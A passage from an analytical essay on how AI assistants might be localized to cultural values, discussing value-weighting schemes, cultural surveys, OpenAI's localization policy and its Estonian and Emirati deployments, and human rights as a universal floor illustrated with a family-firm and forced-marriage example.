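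They give no formula for revising the guess, but the standard one would work as follows. Suppose the assistant estimates how much more the 24-year-old from the family firm cares about conservation than about openness, so that positive numbers favor staying. In the user's country, this difference averages 1 with a variance of 4 (the numbers are invented). The user then makes a remark that suggests −2, and such remarks have an error variance of 1. The revised guess weights each number by one over its variance:

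(1 × 1/4 + (−2) × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = −1.4

The assistant now leans toward leaving, and a second remark like the first would move the guess to about −1.7. The national average loses influence with each remark but never all of it, so the formula departs from what Yao and colleagues want. If the user says outright that family tradition doesn't matter to this decision, an assistant that still adjusts its advice toward the average overrides the user a little. A developer would need a separate rule that drops the average once the user has directly addressed the issue.

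### What Re3Culture measured

More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part, at least 150 from each country. Yao and colleagues checked that participants had a lasting connection to the culture, shown by things such as nationality, language and years of residence, and recruited across ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. Participants filled in the 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They then picked realistic questions that someone might ask an AI, ranked the values that mattered to each question, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid. They did this separately for what they personally thought and for what they believed their community expected.

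Participants could only use a question if they gave it at least 4 points each for importance in their culture, plausibility, and how likely other cultures were to answer it differently. The dataset therefore leaves out questions on which participants expected other cultures to agree. This makes it good for finding cultural differences, but it can't be used to measure how large they are in ordinary conversations.

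Even on these questions, answers varied considerably within a community. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Chance probably inflates the within-culture figure more, because the demographic groups have fewer people. Knowing the community still gives some information about its members' answers, since a small random sample from a community matched that whole community better than the full sample from another country did.

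A more awkward result for the two-level design concerns the questionnaire. Yao and colleagues tested whether a participant's own questionnaire profile could predict which of two values that participant would rank higher for a concrete question. It was right about 53% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of this failure may come from measurement, because this short questionnaire measures individuals only roughly and a language model had to translate the participants' chosen values into Schwartz's ten. But the topic of the question also changes people's priorities. These are the average shares of emphasis across the four cultures:

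| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices | 0.115 | 0.361 |

No single set of weights can reproduce both orders of priority. Whether to leave the family firm is both a personal life choice and a family question, so the advice could depend on how the system classifies it. People's priorities varied more between topics than between cultures. A developer with a limited budget might therefore learn more from asking one community about several topics than from giving the same general questionnaire to several countries.

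Yao and colleagues also tested whether the order of the values affects the answer. A language model judged that 95.3% of the written answers fit the values their writers had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values without changing the answers, 84.5% still fit. This drop supports their conclusion that order matters, but most answers fit either order. Choosing which values are relevant to a question may therefore affect the answer more than setting their exact weights.

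### Telling a model where it comes from

Telling a model to answer as someone from a given country is much cheaper than running a survey. In tests by Yao and colleagues, such prompts brought models' answers closer to the population's, but the answers of small random samples of real people were closer still. The simulated people also varied less than real ones. They resembled adults under 45 more than older adults, and in Singapore they resembled the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities more than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

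In nearly all the cultures, the simulations also matched participants' views of what their community expected more closely than they matched participants' personal beliefs. An assistant prompted to be Korean would thus tend to give a Korean user the opinion that Koreans attribute to other Koreans. That attribution can be outdated or wrong. If most people in the town privately think the 24-year-old should go abroad but assume that everyone else disapproves, such a prompt would reinforce the assumption.

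Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested country prompts by having models write morals for stories. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, 588 morals in all. Models were told to answer as a native speaker from the country and did the same task. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that were close in meaning to the human ones and that human judges preferred. But the models' morals varied markedly less between languages and expressed a narrower set of values.

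The missing variety is probably mostly between individuals rather than between cultures. Two people who read a story in the same language wrote morals barely more alike than two people who read it in different languages (similarity of about 0.43 versus 0.42). Better country prompts would therefore restore only a small part of the variety.

Measurements of a model's cultural values can be unreliable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that a model's apparent values changed with the format of the survey questions, and that prompting it to take a culture's perspective had erratic effects. If a prompt seems to move a model closer to Japanese values, the developer should rephrase the questions and test again before trusting the result.

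Companies also have a lot of data on which of two answers people prefer. PRISM is a dataset of 8,011 conversations between people and language models, linked to a survey of each participant. Yao and colleagues looked at the conversations about values and controversial topics and classified the reasons people gave for preferring an answer. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. People also didn't mention values steadily more often as the difference in values between the two answers increased. Values came up in 5.7% of comments on the most similar pairs, 15.5% and 13.9% in the middle groups, and 10.4% on the most different pairs.

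People may care about values without mentioning them, so 11.4% is probably too low. But a company that tried to learn a country's priorities from such choices would mostly learn which answers people there found useful. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. If both answers on offer express similar values, two people from the same country who disagree can't show it by choosing between them, so the data would also make the country look more united than it is.

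### Negotiating with simulated cultures

Some researchers have tried to automate the negotiation between cultures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained eight models on answers to the World Values Survey from Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. Two of these models at a time negotiate over a disputed question. Each scores its possible proposals like this:

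score = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency measures how similar the proposal is to the model's original position, acceptance measures how similar it is to the other side's proposals, and novelty measures how much it differs from the model's earlier proposals. The negotiation ends when neither side can find a new proposal that improves its score.

The method scored 84% on a measure of how far the two sides had moved toward accepting each other's answers, while two simpler methods scored about 40%. However, the models were supposed to represent each side's values, and they kept only 56% of their original positions on Schwartz's ten values, compared with 50% under the simpler methods.

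More importantly, nobody from these countries took part or could reject the result. Each country also represents a whole cluster of cultures, so Iraq stands in for many other Muslim and African societies. Zhang and colleagues preserved minority opinions in the training data by including each survey answer in proportion to how many people gave it. In the negotiation, though, the model still acts as a single party, so Iraqis who disagree with most Iraqis have no representative of their own. The method could suggest compromises for people to consider, but it can't give them any authority.

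### What OpenAI lets a country change

Negotiations over local versions are already under way. In May 2025, OpenAI offered governments a customized ChatGPT for their citizens, adapted to the local language and culture, through partnerships coordinated with the US government (OpenAI, 2025). It called this "democratic AI" and said the principles involved include preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

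On February 6, 2026, the company published its policy on localization, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The main rules are:

| Rule | Where OpenAI applies it |
|---|---|
| No enabling of severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance | Every deployment |
| No use for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or for weakening people's autonomy or civic participation | Every deployment |
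| Localization may change language and tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | Products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT |
| If the law requires an omission, the answer must state what kind of information is missing and why | The same consumer products |
| The answer must also identify any information added | The same consumer products |

The rules in the first two rows are among OpenAI's "red-line principles". They cover the versions it builds with governments, but the promises about facts and disclosure may not cover a chatbot that a ministry runs for its own officials. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. OpenAI promises not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but it lets developers who build on its models steer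 the models' point of view.

The policy also doesn't specify how much more a local version may favor one value over another, which the two-level design would set with weights. OpenAI wants local versions to reflect "cultural norms and values", but in the family-firm case, both drafts could be factually correct. A version that gave conservation more weight would recommend staying without removing or changing any facts. It might mention the parents' needs first and the university's reputation last, and it isn't clear whether this order would count as a change of tone or of balance.

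Users would not be notified either, because the model would have omitted nothing that the law prohibits. Users who are told that a paragraph is missing can look for it elsewhere, but the feed experiments suggest that they may not notice if their assistant has become more traditional. OpenAI could close this gap by publishing any change in value priorities that it makes for a country, with examples of how the advice differs.

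Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, also separates fixed rules from adjustable ones. A few hard constraints apply regardless of instructions, while businesses and users can change many default behaviors within Anthropic's limits. These permissions depend on a customer's role, not its country, so a ministry that built a service on Claude would be an operator, just as a company would. In both firms' rules, the fixed level consists of prohibitions and duties toward users, and neither firm uses the value circle for it.

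### Estonia's school app

OpenAI's policy names one local version, a pilot for students in Estonia. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI jointly tailored ChatGPT Edu, and their app has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers there. It also listed localizing the tools as work for the next phase, so the adaptation was evidently unfinished.

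Most of this adaptation concerns teaching. The app incorporates the Estonian curriculum and local teaching methods, which is much easier to justify than changing how an assistant weighs tradition against independence. A ministry already responsible for what schools teach also has to consider an app used to teach in them.

The ministry would have considered a European model. Riin Saadjärv, its head of education technology, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the ministry had started negotiating with the French company Mistral, whose product couldn't yet do what Estonia wanted. The ministry did get OpenAI and Google to agree not to train their models on student data and to store the program's data in agreed locations. An auditor can check where data is stored, but it would be much harder to write a contract specifying how strongly a model should value independence, or to prove that a company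 had broken it.

The program's foundation asked the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu to look for risks, and AI Leap has published the 12 that the centre identified. One is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign provider conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that the app may be too weakly grounded in Estonian-language materials and local culture. A third is that an app built in Estonia could be lower in quality and less secure. The assessment covers possible problems rather than observed ones, but it shows that Estonia would face risks with either a foreign or a domestic app.

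We don't yet know how well the app works. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a large randomized trial of its effect on learning, run by the University of Tartu with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI's involvement is a reason to want an outside check too, and the company itself recommended in a November report that governments arrange evaluations suppliers can't veto. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026) summarizes that report in Korean. The report contains no results on learning, but it includes a survey of 182 students, who gave the app an average satisfaction rating of 3.07 out of 5. The students unlikely to recommend the app outnumbered its enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points. These ratings could reflect many things, such as slow software or dull explanations, so we can't tell from them whether the app's values seem Estonian to its users.

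### A political line for Abu Dhabi

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported on a different sort of local version in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). The article said that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 were adapting ChatGPT to the language, political outlook and speech restrictions of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the UAE government would use it. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

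Only one anonymous person described this hope, the parties were still working out the details, and OpenAI may have refused. But the account shows how easily a ruler's opinions can be presented as "culture". OpenAI's commercial partner, G42, had close ties to the state, since its chairman is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser. OpenAI also had financial reasons to be accommodating, because MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares, and OpenAI was trying to raise another $50 billion.

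OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, with notices where local law restricts an answer. This matters because residents could still get answers that nobody had tuned to the government's outlook. The global version doesn't help officials who have to use the government's version at work, or members of the public who deal with those officials.

OpenAI's business with the UAE has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes agreements signed on November 2 that cover government, investment and energy. In one pilot, OpenAI's models help officials check food import applications against Abu Dhabi's regulations. The system can trace each assessment back to a rule, and officials make the final decision. A subsidiary of G42 also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools.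 It isn't clear whether OpenAI and G42 finished the politically tuned chatbot.

The food-import pilot is a better model for state influence than the chatbot that Albergotti describes. An importer can read the regulation, see how the system applied it and complain to an official. A chatbot with a political line would influence its users through emphasis and phrasing, and they would have no rule to dispute.

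China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. Much of the official list of these values, which includes freedom, equality, justice and patriotism, would be acceptable almost anywhere. Conflict arises over whether criticizing a leader is an exercise of freedom or a threat to the state, and under the Chinese rule the state decides. A government that controls how a system interprets values has little need to change which values are listed or how they are weighted.

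### Who speaks for a locality?

Suppose the town where the family firm stands gets its own version of the assistant. The mayor, the national government, a sample of residents, the parents and the 24-year-old could all claim to say what the town values. A good sample of residents would probably give the most accurate description, but describing people's priorities doesn't give researchers a right to impose them on anyone. A government has the authority to make some decisions for everyone, even though it may misjudge what its people value.

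The argument for letting governments set weights starts with self-determination. A country's people already decide together what schools teach and what broadcasters may show, and it would be strange if a company in San Francisco made the final decision on how Estonian students learn about their own society. A model that isn't localized keeps the values its developer and training data gave it, so refusing to localize isn't neutral either. When Zhang and colleagues let their simulated cultures simply debate, the results drifted toward the positions of English-speaking countries. There is also some demand for local versions. More than 80% of the people Yao and colleagues surveyed in four Asian countries considered cultural alignment at least somewhat necessary, though they may have wanted an assistant that understands their culture rather than one whose values their government had chosen.

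If self-determination is the justification, it supports a government only to the extent that the government is accountable to its people. Estonia's ministry answers to an elected parliament, and the foundation behind the app published a list of its program's risks. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and most of its residents are foreign nationals. Neither these residents nor the country's citizens chose the political line that the chatbot would reportedly have followed.

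Elections don't solve the whole problem, because a majority can also be wrong about what suits everyone else. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and an app grounded in Estonian language and culture could do exactly what the ministry asked but serve Russian-speaking students worse. Every group also includes people who reject its customs, and they often have the most reason to ask a machine for advice instead of a relative.

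Yao and colleagues would protect dissenters by letting a user's own values take precedence. This is the best reply to the objection, but it only helps people who tell the assistant their values. In a town with 1,000 24-year-olds, 700 might have a conserving profile and 300 an open one. If the assistant starts everyone with the conserving profile and one in five of the dissenters tells it what they care about, the other 240 still get advice based on the wrong profile. The assistant could reach more of them by asking about values whenever the answer would change its recommendation, as it does in the family-firm case.

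A starting guess can also turn into a stereotype. The risk is greatest when a developer uses country prompts, which tend to reproduce people's assumptions about their neighbors, and when researchers select questions for being culturally distinctive. A user with a Korean name might then get advice about duty to parents before mentioning family. Even if the guess is right on average, the average is a poor guide to an individual's values, and the user may find the guess insulting. Providing information about local customs is safer because it doesn't require guessing what the user values.

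Companies often defend local restrictions as a legal duty. A firm that operates in a country has to obey its laws or leave, and leaving may deprive people of a useful tool. This argument supports specific omissions that a law requires, and OpenAI at least notifies users of them. It doesn't justify adopting a government's outlook where no law requires it. It also doesn't settle what a company should do when the law requires persecution, which is where OpenAI's red lines are supposed to apply.

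Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people can run small open models on their own phones and dissidents can distribute versions that produce answers critical of the authorities. That may be true for people already looking for a different view. But people who don't suspect the official chatbot won't look for a replacement, and subtle changes in emphasis give them little reason to suspect it.

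Who should set the priorities depends on the decision. An accountable government can reasonably set them for a school app if it publishes its changes and lets outsiders examine the results. For private decisions such as leaving a family business, community data can supply a first guess, but the user should have the final say, and no ministry has a good claim to adjust the weights. This arrangement still requires that users can speak freely. In a country that punishes dissent, telling a government-run assistant that one rejects the official values creates a record of dissent, so users may be too afraid to override the weights even if they have the right to.

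## Human rights as the shared level instead of the value circle

Some researchers would build the shared level from rights or moral rules instead of the value circle. The value circle describes how people's goals fit together, while rights and rules limit what people may do to each other in pursuing those goals. For example, a right to free expression is meant to guarantee that users can correct their assistant without fear, which no value profile guarantees.

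Two countries could have citizens with identical maps of values, even though courts in one protect people from the police and police in the other can lock up anyone who insults the president. An AI system given only the value circle would have no reason to call either arrangement better. The circle includes power as well as benevolence, because Schwartz's theory is meant to explain tyrants as well as nurses. Fixing the weight on power at zero wouldn't solve the problem, since people also do serious harm for other values, as when a government detains suspects without trial for security or relatives force a marriage for tradition.

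### The case for rights

Most research on ethical AI comes from Western institutions. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) worry that engineers can therefore spread local values around the world through their products without anyone having defended those values. They want developers to state their values openly and to begin with human rights, using the Universal Declaration that the United Nations adopted in 1948.

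They point out that "human rights" can mean moral claims that people have on one another, a body of law, or a movement of people demanding what they are owed. The law helps allocate responsibility. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles, for example, companies should identify and prevent the harm they do to people's rights. The movement gives engineers and the people affected by their products a common vocabulary, so that someone complaining about a police algorithm can describe an injury to a person as well as a statistical bias.

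The argument for a shared level rests mainly on the moral claims. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, and note that China, Chile, Lebanon and India had representatives on the Declaration's drafting committee. Indigenous movements and protesters in the Arab Spring later claimed these rights as their own. Prabhakaran and colleagues consider respect for rights necessary for ethics but not sufficient. This suits a two-level design, because the shared level can leave many questions to the weights. For example, both answers about leaving the family firm are compatible with the whole Declaration.

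They also rely on the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who calls human rights *relatively universal*. He sees rights as a response to the threats that modern states and markets pose to people almost everywhere. Rights needn't be timeless, and countries can share the concept of a right but interpret and apply it differently. For example, one country can guarantee a fair trial with juries and another with professional judges. This universality doesn't depend on the structure claim, because people in poorer countries need protection from arbitrary arrest even if the value circle flattens into a line there.

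### Gert's moral rules

Dönmez and Falenska take the floor they place beneath local norms and personal settings from a different source, the American philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. Gert lists ten rules that he thinks all rational people would want others to follow. Five prohibit killing, causing pain, disabling, and taking away freedom or pleasure. The other five prohibit deceiving and cheating, and require keeping promises, obeying the law and doing one's duty. Dönmez and Falenska give serious harm, deception and coercion as examples of what the floor would exclude.

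Gert's rules have exceptions. Someone may break a rule if an impartial, rational person could be willing for everyone to know that they may break it in the same circumstances. For example, a surgeon may cause pain to a patient who consents. Gert accepts that impartial people sometimes disagree about an exception, so a developer who copied the ten rules into a system would still have to decide how the system should judge exceptions.

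The rules to obey the law and to do one's duty also bring local differences into the shared level, because laws and duties vary from place to place. If a law requires people to report dissidents, the rule to obey it conflicts with the rule against taking away freedom. The Declaration is more specific, since it names rights such as a fair trial and political participation. A longer list protects people in more situations, but it also contains more that they can disagree about.

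### From survey findings to recommendations

Dönmez and Falenska say that social science can clarify what values and norms are but cannot decide which of them should govern an AI system. The reason becomes clear when we write out the simplest argument for the two-level design:

1. People nearly everywhere experience the same relations among values.
2. People and countries differ in how important they consider those values.
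3. Therefore, AI systems ought to hold the relations fixed and let localities or users set the weights.

The argument draws a conclusion about what developers ought to do from premises that describe people. The philosopher David Hume observed in the 18th century that factual premises alone cannot establish a conclusion of this kind. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) illustrates this with a cruder argument, which would fail even if its premise were true: few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical.

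Researchers rarely argue openly that AI systems should act on local priorities because Schwartz's values are found worldwide. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, write that the worldwide evidence for these values provides "a solid basis" for using the theory in different places. That is unobjectionable if it means that developers in many countries can use the same vocabulary, but it needs a further premise if it means that systems should act on whatever priorities they find there.

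Kim, Donaldson and Hooker test the obvious premise that machines ought to have our values. It makes the argument valid but is hard to accept. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that imitated them would cheat too. Few people would choose a machine as honest as the average person over one that is always honest. People don't even want their neighbors to have all the values those neighbors show.

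A better premise is that a system ought to respect the values of the people it serves. This supports adjustable weights, but it favors the user's weights over those of a town or a ministry. It doesn't require the value circle, because someone whose values fit no known pattern deserves the same respect. If everyone's values deserve respect, a system also can't serve one person by treating someone else as a mere tool. A developer still has to judge which choices reveal people's values, because some express only a passing whim or social pressure, as Spizzirri notes in *The Specification Trap* (2026).

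A defender could also argue that a system serving people with different beliefs should explain itself in terms they all understand. This resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's ideal of *public reason*. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes it as the way citizens should reason about fundamental political questions when they hold power over one another as equals but don't share a religion or philosophy. The circle does provide widely understood terms, since people in most countries would know what an assistant meant if it said that one answer puts tradition ahead of independence. But a prisoner can understand that the police value order, whereas public reason requires reasons that the prisoner could accept as an equal, and the circle contains none. The defender's premise therefore justifies using Schwartz's terms in explanations, but not acting on a particular set of weights.

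The third candidate is fair procedure. Gabriel, a co-author of Prabhakaran's, argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse without first agreeing on the correct moral theory. One way to find them is through Rawls's *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. A Buddhist might reject torture because of the suffering it causes, and a Christian because every person bears the image of God. Both accept a rule that they can hold others to. This agreement is quite different from the one Schwartz found, since most of his respondents didn't know that their ratings formed a circle and nobody asked them to endorse it.

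A vote on the weights is fair only if people already have some rights, including the right to take part. As a historical warning, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker cite Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837–38, where delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. That procedure was unfair because it gave the people it excluded no equal say.

Rawls's consensus also depends on a moral judgment, because it has to include only *reasonable* doctrines, those whose followers are willing to live with others on fair terms. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns against assuming a global consensus, because some traditions put collective stability or institutional authority above certain other values. Rawls himself expected less agreement between societies than within a democratic one, and his list of rights for all peoples is much shorter than the Declaration. A developer can probably find wide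 agreement on a short list, such as freedom from slavery, but will have to defend a longer one against people who reject it.

Human rights need a moral premise just as the two-level design does, since their support in many traditions is also only a fact about what people think. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that preferences are evidence for alignment but not its final standard. Rights still have an advantage over the circle, because accepting a right means accepting that certain acts are off limits. We could accept all three premises about respect, explanation and procedure and still not learn from the circle which acts to prohibit.

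### Values without an exchange rate

Even above a floor, weights may be the wrong tool. In the open profile from the family-firm example, openness has a weight of 0.4 and conservation has 0.1, so one point of openness always makes up for four points of conservation. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that fundamental values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure of this kind, so choosing one can mean losing something important that no amount of the other replaces. Spizzirri concludes that there are no correct weights for better data to reveal.

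Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains how to recognize such a case by slightly improving one of the options. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they aren't equal. With equal weights of 0.25 on openness and conservation, the draft that recommends studying abroad and the draft that recommends staying tied at 2.9. Suppose the university offers a small scholarship, which raises the first draft's score on self-enhancement from 4 to 5 and its total to 3.1. If the two options had been equally good, the scholarship would settle the matter, just as an extra dollar would settle a choice between two identical jobs. But a 24-year-old torn between aging parents and a new life will probably still be torn, which suggests that the options are incommensurable.

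A weighted sum can't represent that situation, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as *on a par*, meaning that we can compare them but none of "better", "worse" and "equal" fits. Chang and Wang both think that people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, without learning new facts. The 24-year-old might commit to being someone who stays, and Chang would say that this commitment creates a reason to stay. An assistant that declares a winner by 0.2 points interferes with this deliberation.

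A few philosophers think hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. If they are right, correct weights may exist, but an assistant wouldn't know them.

Computer scientists can avoid weights by keeping every option that no other option beats on all counts, a set called the *Pareto frontier*. Wang cites researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States, removed the clearly inferior ones and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Both family-firm drafts would be on the frontier, because each does better than the other on two values. But the frontier often includes too many options. Wang notes that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on it, because the cake does better on taste, even though nobody would find that choice hard.

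Spizzirri adds that a system that acts must eventually pick one option from the frontier. To do so, it has to apply weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. An assistant giving career advice can ask the user, but a self-driving car usually doesn't have time, so the objection is more serious for systems that act on their own.

One reply is that weights are only rough summaries of what someone cares about. An assistant could use a range of weights and recommend an option only if it wins throughout the range. Suppose the user's weight on openness is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, conservation gets the rest of 0.5, and the other weights stay the same. These are the totals after the scholarship offer:

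| Weight on openness | Study abroad | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

With the scholarship, the recommendation still changes within the range, so the assistant would present both drafts and explain what each sacrifices. If two jobs differed only in pay, the better-paid one would win at every weight. This method therefore passes the small-improvement test without creating hard choices where there are none. It also keeps real conflicts between values visible to the people deliberating, a demand that *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) finds in Berlin, the philosopher Bernard Williams and Rawls's later work.

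The other reply is to treat some matters as rules instead of weighing them. A system can first discard every option that breaks a rule, then use weights to choose among the rest. This fits cases where people reject a trade at any rate, such as exchanging someone's freedom for a business deal. But it can't cover every conflict, because rights also limit each other, as freedom of expression and privacy do. If two rules with absolute priority together exclude every option, the system has nothing left to choose. The rules therefore have to be few and narrow, or someone has to decide which rule gives way.

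### A forced marriage

Suppose the parents who own the family firm have promised their main supplier a marriage between the two families' children. The 24-year-old refuses, and the parents ask an assistant for help. Draft C advises them to hide the 24-year-old's passport and announce a wedding date. Draft D tells them that both partners must consent to a marriage and suggests offering the supplier a long-term contract instead. A scoring program rates the drafts as before.

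| | Openness to change | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Total, conserving profile | Total, open profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Draft D | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Under the conserving profile, the assistant helps the parents force the marriage. Draft C may well serve tradition as they understand it, so the scoring program hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The problem is that the parents' weights determine whether their child keeps a basic freedom.

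The Declaration's Article 16 requires the free and full consent of both spouses. A floor based on it would remove draft C before the program added anything up. Subtracting points for a violation would reliably get the same result only if the penalty were large enough. With a penalty of 1, draft C falls to 2.2 and loses. But if a family put 0.8 on conservation and 0.2 on self-enhancement, draft C would still beat draft D after the penalty, 3.8 to 2.0. Totals on this scale can't differ by more than 4, so a penalty above 4 would always be enough if at least one draft respects the right. Such a penalty differs from a prohibition only when every draft violates the right, because it would still let the least bad one through.

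Attitudes that favor draft C could easily enter a local profile. *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025) uses a survey question about whether a girl should honor her family's decision on marriage even if she doesn't want to marry. If a developer turned a country's average answer into a weight, other people's opinions would help determine whether the girl's consent counts. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a national survey in India in which 44% of men justified wife-beating in at least one scenario. An assistant shouldn't defer to such attitudes, even if a survey measures them accurately.

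The floor still leaves a good deal to local custom. Many people want their relatives to introduce them to possible partners, and an assistant that treated every arranged marriage as forced would insult them and be of little use. Pressure from relatives is harder to judge. Hiding a passport is clearly coercion and a mother saying she would be sad is not, but threatening to cut off a child who depends on the family firm for income is much closer to the line. Article 16 doesn't define exactly when consent stops being free, so someone has to interpret it.

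A written right also does little if a model applies it inconsistently. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, generated 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights from the Declaration, translated them into seven more languages, and asked eleven models for their opinions. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models were more favorable to restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They were more accepting of restrictions when the government had declared an emergency, especially after a natural disaster.

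Some of these restrictions may be justified, such as a government closing roads after an earthquake, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model has ignored a right. But translating the same scenario into Hindi doesn't make the restriction any more justified. Four people who judged 20 of the scenarios also favored restrictions less than most of the models did in their written answers, though four people are too few to set a standard.

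Samway and colleagues then told models to answer as a staunch defender either of individual rights or of government authority. In English, the two instructions moved the average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 averaged 2.27 without instructions and nearly 5 as a defender of government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 2.4 with the same instruction. These are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the results still show why a developer should test a floor in every language and with every local profile. An instruction to defend government authority isn't very different from a profile with high weights on security and conformity, and it removed almost all of Gemma's resistance to restricting rights.

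### Is the floor Western?

A relativist would ask what entitles a developer to overrule a society's own morality. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that in the World Values Survey, 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. If right and wrong depend on the society, a floor that forbids an assistant from defending wife-beating imposes New Zealand's morality on Tajikistan.

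But a national percentage combines the opinions of people who would do the beating with those of people who would suffer it. A wife doesn't lose her claim to safety because her neighbors disagree with it. The relativist's argument also relies on a universal rule that people shouldn't impose their morality on others. If that rule protects Tajikistan from a foreign company, it is hard to see why it wouldn't protect a wife from her husband. Donnelly's view avoids this problem and still allows for real differences, because countries can agree that wives have a right to safety while organizing shelters, courts and divorce in many ways.

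The decolonial objection is about power and doesn't require relativism. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) compares companies that keep control of their models to colonial powers, because these companies decide what is right and wrong for communities that can't change the result. Even with an aim like harmlessness, the company decides whom the system should not harm. Varshney extends the criticism to the Universal Declaration, which Anthropic used in an earlier constitution for Claude. The Declaration's history gives the objection some force. When the UN adopted it, 48 of the 58 members voted for it and none voted against, but much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Saudi Arabia was among the eight members that abstained, partly because of the article on marriage.

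Varshney's alternative draws on Hindu thought and also has two levels. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is the set of common duties, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is what is right for a particular person in a particular role. A doctor who believes in truthfulness may lie to spare a patient shock, and a soldier who believes in nonviolence may kill in battle. The particular duty can therefore override the common one, whereas in a design with a floor, local rules can only add to the common ones. This handles exceptions better than a rigid rule, but it gives less protection to anyone whose assigned role is to obey. The parents in the marriage case could say that arranging a match is a parent's duty and accepting it is a child's.

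Varshney acknowledges related problems, including patriarchal texts and the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. Varshney also notes that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. The objection therefore gives communities a good reason to demand a say in what the floor includes, but it doesn't entitle a government that claims to speak for them to remove it.

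Other critics object to the idea of a person that underlies both rights and weights. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) connects Western ideas of autonomy with an individualism that overlooks people's relationships, and discusses an alternative based on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through others. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, questions whether values exist inside individuals in a form that researchers can extract, measure and optimize. On this account, values emerge from what people do together and depend on what those activities mean to them.

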